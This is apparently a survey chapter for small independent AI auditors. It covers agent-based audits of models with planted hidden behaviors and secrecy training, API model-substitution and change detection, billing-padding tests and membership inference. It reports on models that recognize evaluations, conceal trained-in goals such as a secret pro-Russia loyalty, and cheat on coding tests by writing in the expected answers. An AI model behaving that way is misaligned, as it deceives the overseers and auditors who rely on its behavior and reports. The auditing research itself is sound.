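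Models also often recognize a Petri conversation as a test. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. These changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, but they also made the opportunities for misbehavior less conspicuous. Some models seem to have missed those opportunities, so a better score on the more realistic version may not reflect better behavior. Anthropic describes an add-on to Petri 3.0 that tests a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software, but an outside auditor rarely has either. Small auditors also risk losing their accounts, since providers may block customers who send many harmful requests.

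Petri is meant for discovering behaviors, while Bloom measures how often a named behavior occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model analyzes the auditor's description of the behavior, invents scenarios that might produce it, and plays out the conversations with the target. A judge then scores the conversations. The main result is the share that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom now exists as an extension of Petri, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists more than 20 ready-made behaviors.

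Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by giving Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks. With 50 conversations per model, Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. Another quirk was encouraging emotional attachment, and according to Bloom's summary, the unaltered model did this at concerning levels in 40% of conversations. An auditor with no second model for comparison could easily have mistaken this ordinary behavior for a planted quirk.

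The choice of investigator matters in Bloom too. For a quirk that made the model increasingly peppy during a conversation, most of the models that played the user produced a gap of about six points between the altered and unaltered versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only one point. The best judge's scores agreed fairly well with human scores on 40 transcripts, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Bloom can also save effort by generating variants of a few scenarios, but this loses as much information as grouping prompts does elsewhere.

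### What agents found in 56 altered models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested investigator agents on far more planted failures than earlier work, such as the 2025 contest over a single model with a hidden objective. The researchers gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviors, none of which involves sandbagging. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only with a particular topic or user. One makes the model skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, and another makes it give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. A third makes it subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, a kind of secret loyalty that *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examines separately.

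The researchers trained each behavior into four copies of the model. Two copies learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. The researchers then trained all four not to confess. One copy in each pair only learned to imitate evasive answers, while the other went through KTO, a training method that also penalizes confessions.

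The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. By default, it could write system prompts, send messages and continue conversations. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each altered model in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting. The table shows the overall success rates they report for nine of the settings.

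| Help given to the agent | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or control of the reply's start | Gray-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a prompt-writing assistant | Gray-box | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with a prompt-writing assistant | Gray-box | 53.2% |
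| Control of the reply's start with a prompt-writing assistant | Gray-box | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent supplies raw text and the model continues it, without the usual user and assistant roles. In user-turn sampling, the model writes what the *user* would say next. The agent can also control the start of the reply by forcing the model to continue from words such as "My secret goal is". These three tools barely changed the success rate until the researchers added a second model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them, and returned all the results.

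The 58% average combines very different success rates for models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. With text completion and the assistant, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models that had learned secrecy by imitation, and in 83% on those trained with KTO. The 58% average implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because they learned the behavior from raw text, so continuing a document can reproduce it. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. Averaged over all settings, agents succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

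Using plain chat, the auditor reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary replies, including flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. It identified a model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a model that gives in to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64, perhaps because the behavior often takes several turns to appear. It rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs.

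The agent found the favoritism through user-turn sampling with the assistant in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this and tested how the model treated people from different companies. The sampling gave the agent an idea that plain chat did not provide, which the agent then confirmed with ordinary questions.

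The white-box tools raised the average success rate for only some of the models. They included steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and methods that translate activations into words or recognizable features. On document-trained models that had learned secrecy by imitation, the average rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%, and on models trained with KTO, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The two best tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language, and steering toward the answers a model gives when someone else writes the start of its reply. Each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviors.

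These results show how well one small agent used these particular tools, so they don't establish that access to a model's internals is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned some of the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may make those tools look slightly better than they would on new models.

### Why evidence did not become a correct guess

Agents often failed even when they could have obtained useful evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion but not the assistant, they never used text completion. When they could control the start of a reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assistant helped because it produced many varied prompts, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

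Misleading evidence also distracted agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many prompts as agents using plain chat. Half of these agents used their prompts to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which plain-chat agents almost never raised. Steering toward honesty made models confess to problems they didn't have, and agents spent time investigating the false confessions.

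Petri still helped with some behaviors. With its summaries, agents recognized the model that gives in to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but they recognized the animal-welfare model in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its 106 default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. An auditor with seeds about the product's purpose might do better. Chatting with the target before reading Petri's results also seems sensible, though the researchers did not test that order.

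Other agents saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm of the model that gets peppier during a conversation, but agents interpreted it as a tendency to please the user. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agents then asked generic coding questions instead of testing for this kind of cheating. Checking whether evidence fits a known behavior is much easier than thinking of the behavior, so a success rate on planted failures that the auditor can name in advance is weak evidence of how well open-ended probing works.

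### What a small auditor can take from this

The reference auditor has text-only API access, so the comparable result is 35.5%, not 58%. The three best tools all need an API that accepts raw text, lets the customer sample the user's turn, or lets the customer write the start of the reply. Many commercial APIs offer none of these. Petri turns off the option to write the start of the reply by default because many frontier models no longer allow it. An auditor can use all three tools on a downloadable model, but the results may not apply to a product built on it.

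The prompt-writing assistant doesn't need special access. An auditor can have one model write 100 varied questions, send them all to the target through ordinary chat, and read the replies together. This might provide part of the benefit, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested the assistant only with the three gray-box tools. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also raise the success rate. However, the researchers note that planted failures may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training leaves clearer traces.

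The 35.5% success rate is generous, because an agent needed only one correct guess out of ten to succeed. Without sending any queries, someone could list common complaints about chatbots, such as flattery, giving in to users, self-promotion, emotional manipulation and invented citations. These loosely match five of the 14 behaviors, or 36%. The agents clearly did more than list common complaints, since they found the animal-welfare model almost every time and often missed the one that gives in to users. But without a comparison with guesses made without queries, we can't tell how much of the success rate came from the investigation.

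Sheshadri and colleagues report no runs on models without a planted behavior, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, because the agent had to list ten guesses no matter what it found. Some guesses counted as wrong may describe real quirks of Llama that the researchers never planted.

A separate check on the altered models shows why auditors should try to reproduce what they find. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviors. It found one reproducible problem. Models trained with KTO sometimes added an invented user message to the end of their reply. A mistake in the training data caused this, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The other flagged behaviors appeared in fewer than 1% of roughly 17,000 new samples.

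More runs increase the chance of a correct guess, but they also produce more wrong ones. If one run in 16 finds a behavior, 20 runs have a 72% chance of finding it at least once. At GPT-6.1 Sol prices, 20 runs as long as those in AuditBench might cost $20 to $40. They would produce up to 200 guesses, with nothing to show which one is right.

The auditor therefore has to test each guess by stating it as a precise claim and sending new prompts to both the product and a comparison model. The prompts that suggested the problem don't count as evidence, because the auditor selected them for looking odd. An auditor with ten guesses should lower the false-alarm rate for each test from 5% to about 0.5%, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

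Testing ten leads, with 50 five-turn conversations per lead on each of the two models, takes 5,000 queries, half the reference auditor's budget. This gives roughly a 75% chance of confirming a behavior that appears in 40% of conversations with the product and 10% with the comparison model. However, a rival's model also differs from the product in other ways, and the comparison will miss any fault that both share.

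### Why agents do better on a clinical model

An investigator agent was far more successful in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, November 2026). The researchers trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die, or whether they would die or become dependent. They made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

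GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had planted flaws. It could only run code that sent invented patients to the model and returned the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs (96%) on the 24 flawed models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on 24 models rather than 72 runs. All three misses came from one model with the weakest reversed risk factor.

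This succeeded mainly because the models accept only 25 inputs, each with a known meaning. Twenty-one are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has an irregular heartbeat. An auditor can start from one invented patient and test every combination of up to three yes answers with 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 queries. With a few dozen more, the auditor can vary age one year at a time and reveal a sudden jump in the model's output. A chatbot has no comparable list of inputs because users can write anything.

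The models also return an exact number, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome), and always give the same answer to the same patient. In one copy, the researchers lowered the log-odds by 1 for women with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. If f(a, b) is the prediction for a patient with or without each of the two features, an auditor can calculate

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

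In a model where the two effects add up, the result is zero. The planted flaw shifts it by −1, so four queries are enough to measure the effect. A model may also have learned a real interaction between the two features, so the auditor has to judge whether the result makes medical sense. With a chatbot, the auditor would need many repeated samples and somebody to grade them.

The task was also less open-ended than AuditBench. The prompt asked for problems of exactly these three kinds, though it did not mention planted flaws. A script the researchers wrote to look for these problems found all 24 flaws, including the one GPT-6 Astra missed. The script had the advantage of a list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what an agent would find if nobody told it what kind of flaw to expect.

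Unlike AuditBench, this study included clean models, and the agent reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them. Across all runs, 60% of the checkable reports failed the researchers' test. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The agent listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. If an auditor raised the alarm only when the first problem listed passed the test, the power would be at least 94% and the false-alarm rate 25%. Some of those false alarms may be real irregularities that the clean models learned from the patient data.

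This approach suits products that turn a short form into a score, such as some lending or insurance tools. Rounding to whole percentages would not hide flaws this large, since adding 1 to the log-odds raises a predicted risk of 20% to about 40%. If the product returns only "approve" or "reject", though, the auditor can detect the same flaw only by first finding applicants close enough to the threshold for it to change the decision.

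## Checking which model an API is serving

Every audit described so far ends in a claim about a particular model, but an API customer has only the provider's word for which model wrote the replies. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model or by running a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Models also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor may therefore want to know whether an API serves the advertised model, whether that model has changed since last month, and whether the provider is billing honestly.

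### Comparing two sets of replies

Auditors usually answer the first question with a two-sample test. The auditor collects one set of replies from a source known to be genuine and another from the API, then tests whether the same model could plausibly have produced both. The auditor has to compare whole sets rather than individual replies because one model's replies to the same prompt vary.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had each source continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two replies to the same snippet by counting the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

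(average similarity within the genuine set) + (average similarity within the API's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two genuine replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies at 13, and a genuine reply and an API reply at 9. The distance is 12 + 13 − 18 = 7. If one model had written everything, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To test whether chance could produce a 7, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of at least 7, the auditor reports a difference between the two sets.

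With about 250 replies from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies of five open models and copies that added a hidden watermark to their text. In summer 2024, the researchers used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed measurably from those of Meta's released weights.

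An auditor who asks the same odd question ten times is easy to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a test that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one to the API only once. The auditor runs the genuine model locally, generates perhaps 100 replies to the same prompt, and ranks the API's reply among them by how likely its words are under that model. If the API serves the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly.

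Both tests can raise false alarms about honest providers, who may run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties, or default system prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, ran the rank test on four genuine models and got false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. When they added the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the average false alarm rate rose to 37%, and for one model it reached 97%. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, varied the system prompt and temperature of five genuine models, and the test from *Model Equality Testing* raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials.

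### Counting the replies that don't fit

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for providers whose settings are unknown. A setting such as temperature makes all of a provider's replies a little more or less predictable. If a provider secretly answers one request in ten with a different model, only those replies should look unusual.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each. The auditor then runs the advertised model on their own hardware and has it process each reply token by token. The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and a token with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect in total and how much that total should vary. Each reply gets the score

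z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the expected total surprise under the model is 40 with a standard deviation of 8, and the actual total is 68, the score is 3.5. Replies the model generated should score around zero.

The wrong temperature would shift all of these scores, and the auditor doesn't know which temperature the provider uses. The auditor therefore tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings would cause. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3.

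If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest provider would produce such a reply once in 740. Real settings produce more of them, so the auditor has to calibrate the threshold. Mei and colleagues generated replies from the advertised model under 16 to 19 plausible settings and simulated 2,000 honest audits for each. For each setting, they found the count that only about 5% of honest audits exceed. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between five and eight replies out of 200.

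The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the list of plausible settings. When the researchers left out the settings that penalize repetition, the rate on the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. When they included those settings, the rate did not exceed 3.5% on any endpoint in that part of the study.

The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it, with replies capped at 30 tokens and at 400 tokens. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and nearly all the others were below 2%. These figures leave out providers with unusual setups. One provider that adds its own system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although it may well have been serving the right model. Two heavily quantized copies of Gemma triggered it in about a third of audits with long replies, and whether those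 were false alarms depends on what the provider promised.

The next table gives the test's power with 200 requests when a provider answers 5%, 10% or 25% of them with a substitute model. The first figure in each cell is for short replies and the second for long ones.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
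| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% / 69% | 83% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% / 74% | 73% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% / 19% | 33% / 69% | 73% / 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 11% / 0% | 42% / 0% | 78% / 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% / 95% | 89% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
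| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 54% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

If a provider replaces 10% of replies, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute. For short Qwen replies the threshold was seven, so roughly eight of those 20 have to score above 3. A model from another developer usually writes enough text that is improbable under the advertised model to reach that count, but the previous release of the same model often doesn't.

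The most worrying result in the table is the zero for the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform. The test never caught a 10% substitution of this model in long replies, even when the number of requests was doubled to 400. When the same release came from another provider, the test had a power of 69%, which rose to 93% with 400 requests. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the platform's default settings may keep the model from producing unlikely words, which would leave few outliers to count. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out that a provider is still serving an older version.

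Mei and colleagues also calibrated the two older tests on the same range of honest settings. With 200 requests for short replies, both had zero power against a 10% substitution. The comparison wasn't neutral, since the researchers had adapted these tests to their own setup. But the result makes sense, because a threshold loose enough to accept every honest setting will also accept a small substitution.

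Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, not counting the calibration. The reference auditor could run 50 such audits with 10,000 queries. The main obstacle is that the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to score the replies, so the test works for open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, but nobody outside Anthropic can run it on Claude.

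### Comparing a reseller with the official API

Many customers buy access to closed models from a reseller. The auditor can't inspect the weights, but can usually use the developer's official API as the reference.

Fang and colleagues propose Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), which relies on facts so obscure that models often get them wrong. Suppose an auditor asks for the height of a minor Norwegian waterfall. One model might always answer 148 meters and another 210. Both might be wrong, but the auditor only needs each model's answer to be stable. Common facts are less useful because most models answer correctly, and if a question is too obscure, a model's answer changes each time. In tests on four models, using questions between these extremes, the original model repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave that same answer 44% to 79% of the time.

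To build the fingerprint, the auditor asks the official model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, asks about each one several times under different settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. The auditor then asks those questions again to measure how often the official API's answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.3% of the answers to 224 questions changed. That figure could be too low by chance, so KBF uses its 99% upper bound, about 4.4%. KBF would then flag a reseller's endpoint if at least 16 of its 224 answers, or about 7%, were mismatches. Of the six resellers of this model that the researchers report in detail, four had mismatch rates between 2% and 6%, and the other two had rates of 13% and 44%.

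In controlled tests with 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. Sixteen clean trials are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. A later round with newer models had 28 trials and no false alarms, which puts the upper bound for that round at about 10%. KBF also raised no false alarms in the 30 trials with varied system prompts and temperatures that the older test had failed.

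Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF detected it 95% of the time once the reseller sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar quality. API-TAIL can often detect smaller shares, but it requires access to the model's weights.

An audit costs at most $0.67, the price for GPT-6 Astra. Writing the questions for six flagship models cost another $7.07 in total, and the auditor can reuse them until the developer updates the model. Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the flagged endpoints were advertised as Claude models. Some platforms sold the same Claude model at both a low and a high price. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed the audit on five of seven platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one.

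### What unofficial resellers deliver

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer closed models, often in countries the developer doesn't serve, without documenting where their access comes from. They found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that compares an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the best match was a different model from the one advertised.

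Some of these may be false alarms, depending on the tool's error rate. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But in tests by Fang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine models, a rate that would produce seven or eight false alarms among 24 honest endpoints. The two-sample test from *Model Equality Testing* also found differences in 40 of the 66 comparisons Zhang and colleagues ran, though different settings could explain some of those.

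The tool may also identify the wrong substitute. At two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 best matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to score that high, so the endpoints were probably serving another model, possibly GPT-5 itself.

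An endpoint can pass the identity check and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. The safety results also differed. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by flipping the letters, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 (higher is worse), compared with about 0.67 through the resellers. Testing through a reseller would therefore have made Gemini look safer than it was. Higher prices didn't predict better accuracy.

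### Detecting that a model has changed

An auditor who has neither the weights nor a second source for the model can still compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones. This costs very little and can reveal changes over time, but it can't expose a substitution that was there from the first day.

The most sensitive method needs gray-box access because it reads log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests, partly because providers process requests in batches, so the auditor averages each token's log-probability over ten requests before the suspected change and ten after it. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the before and after averages. Shuffling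 the requests between the two groups shows how large a difference chance could produce.

If the API returns only text, the auditor can look for prompts on which the model's two likeliest next tokens are almost exactly tied. Chauvin and colleagues call these border inputs, and their method B3IT. If the two tokens' raw scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the first token beats the second with probability

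1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When d is zero, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update to the model shifts d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt with one clearly favored token is useless at such a low temperature, because a small change to the model doesn't change the output.

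Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding makes them fairly common. To find them with B3IT, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers. Every later check sends each of the five prompts three times. If nothing has changed, a tied prompt gives three identical answers 25% of the time by luck, but all five prompts do so in only about 0.1% of checks.

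The researchers tested these methods on open models they had altered slightly, for example with a little fine-tuning. The AUC measures how well a method separates altered copies from unaltered ones. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the API must return | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
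| *Model Equality Testing* at temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |

The first figure comes from five models and the others from nine. When the researchers compared log-probability tracking with B3IT on the same nine models, log-probability tracking still performed slightly better. Both methods could usually detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

B3IT costs about 16 times as much as log-probability tracking, but it works with many more APIs. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. B3IT found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 endpoints, but these were selected for being cheap, so the result is only weak evidence about expensive flagship models. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

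B3IT fits easily within the reference auditor's budget. On most APIs, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests. Even if each of the five inputs took that many, the auditor would have 2,250 queries left after recording the normal answers, enough for five months of daily checks at 15 queries each.

Providers sometimes change their models without notice. Log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. For most of the others, nobody outside the provider knows whether the change was real.

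Even when an alarm is correct, the auditor can't tell from it why the model's output changed. New hardware, a software update, an edited system prompt and a different model can each change next-token probabilities. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters for safety. One step of fine-tuning can trigger an alarm without any effect a user would notice, and a change that removes the model's refusals might trigger one that looks the same. To find out, the auditor has to repeat the earlier safety or bias tests and compare the results. Frequent cheap checks are useful mainly for deciding when to do that. If there is no alarm, the model may still have changed in ways that don't affect the first token, such as ending its responses sooner to save computing. A provider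 could also easily recognize one-letter prompts as an auditor's and handle them differently.

### Checking the bill

A provider that charges by the token can overcharge by reporting too many tokens or by making the model write more than it needs to. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of commercial gateways that found bills off by up to 62.8%. If the developer has published the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the auditor can recount the visible reply but not any hidden reasoning. A small excess in the visible reply may still be hard to prove, because the same text can often be split in more than one way. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a provider that reported a longer split could inflate the count by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

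Chen and colleagues focused on padding, in which the provider reports the token count correctly but secretly makes replies longer. A hidden instruction to explain everything in detail is enough. They tried five techniques on four open models, and each made answers to short science questions at least ten times as long on average. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average, so a customer might not notice.

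Reply length alone doesn't reveal padding, because some models are naturally wordy. One test relies on the finding that a model already padding its replies hardly responds to a further request for length. It sends each of 20 multiple-choice questions twice in separate requests, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer, for a total of 40 queries. A question scores 0 if the second reply is more than 60% longer than the first, 1 if it is up to 60% longer, and 2 if it isn't longer at all. The auditor adds up the three highest scores and flags the model as padding if the total is at least 3.

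Suppose the original reply has 100 tokens. A second reply scores 0 if it has 220 tokens, 1 if it has 140, and 2 if it has 95. One question that scores 2 and another that scores 1 are enough to raise an alarm, even if the other 18 look normal. This helps catch a provider that pads only some of its replies.

The test raised the alarm 85.1% of the time, averaged over every possible share of padded requests from none to all. The rate is lower for a provider that pads only a few. The false-alarm rate averaged less than 2% under each of three harmless system-prompt settings, though it was 7.3% for one model and prompt. With 50 questions instead of 20, the average alarm rate rose to 94.4%, and the false-alarm rate without a system prompt was only 0.35%.

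Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services and flagged seven. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest total that triggers the alarm. All seven sold GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while none of the four services selling GPT-4o-mini triggered it. The researchers don't claim that any of the services was cheating. They had set the thresholds using open-weight models, so the newer GPT models may have triggered the alarm because they respond less to a request for longer answers. An auditor can check this explanation by sending the same 40 queries to OpenAI's own API. If the official model also triggers the alarm, the result isn't evidence against the reseller.

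## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained its chatbot on her books, and a hospital may worry that a model has learned from patients' letters. An auditor may want to check whether the training data contained the questions of a public benchmark, because if it did, the model's score may reflect memorization instead of ability. This problem is known as benchmark contamination.

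Most methods need log-probabilities, so they require gray-box access, and even then they rarely identify a single text reliably. The evidence is much stronger if the model reproduces the text, if the auditor can test many texts together, or if the publisher planted a random string in advance.

### Scoring how familiar a text looks

Training adjusts a model to predict its training texts, so it should predict them better than similar texts it has never processed. The simplest membership score is the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. If every token had a probability of 14%, the loss would be about 2. An auditor using this score flags every text with a loss below some threshold as training data.

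Some texts have a low loss only because they are easy to predict. A refinement named after the compression program zlib adjusts for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text usually compresses well. Suppose a safety notice and an essay each have 500 words. The notice repeats the same warnings, has a loss of 1.2 and compresses to 600 bytes. The essay has a loss of 2.4 and compresses to 1,500 bytes. The notice looks more like training data by loss alone, but the essay does after the division because its score is lower (0.0016, against 0.0020 for the notice).

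The likelihood-ratio attack measures a text's difficulty by training many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of these models train on the text in question, and the auditor checks whether the target resembles the models trained with it or those trained without it. Suppose the loss on the text averages 2.0 in the models trained with it and 2.2 in the models trained without it, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.05, the ratio of the two curves at that point is e^(−0.125)/e^(−1.125), so the observed loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it did not.

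### Why an accusation needs a low false-alarm rate

Researchers usually summarize such a score by its AUC, which here is the probability that the score ranks a random member (a text in the training data) as more likely to be a member than a random non-member. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that wrongly flag half of all non-members. An auditor who accuses a developer of training on a text needs the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the test flags when it also flags only, say, 1% of non-members.

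The same test can look much stronger on one of these measures than on the other. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer has published its data and training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The developer's original model had processed the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it served as an almost ideal reference model. For 4,832 pairs of new documents, where the chosen document was inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test identified only 3.8% of members.

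Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 articles, of which 50 were in the training data. A test with these error rates would flag about two of the 50 and nine or ten of the other 950, so only 17% of the flagged articles would have been in the training data. If only two of the 1,000 articles were in the data, that share would fall below 1%.

Some texts are easier to identify than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, they detected 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition also makes a text easier to detect. The test detected 14% of papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These three figures are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs. A much-copied press release is therefore a better candidate for this test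 than an article that appeared on one website.

### Tests that detected dates instead of training

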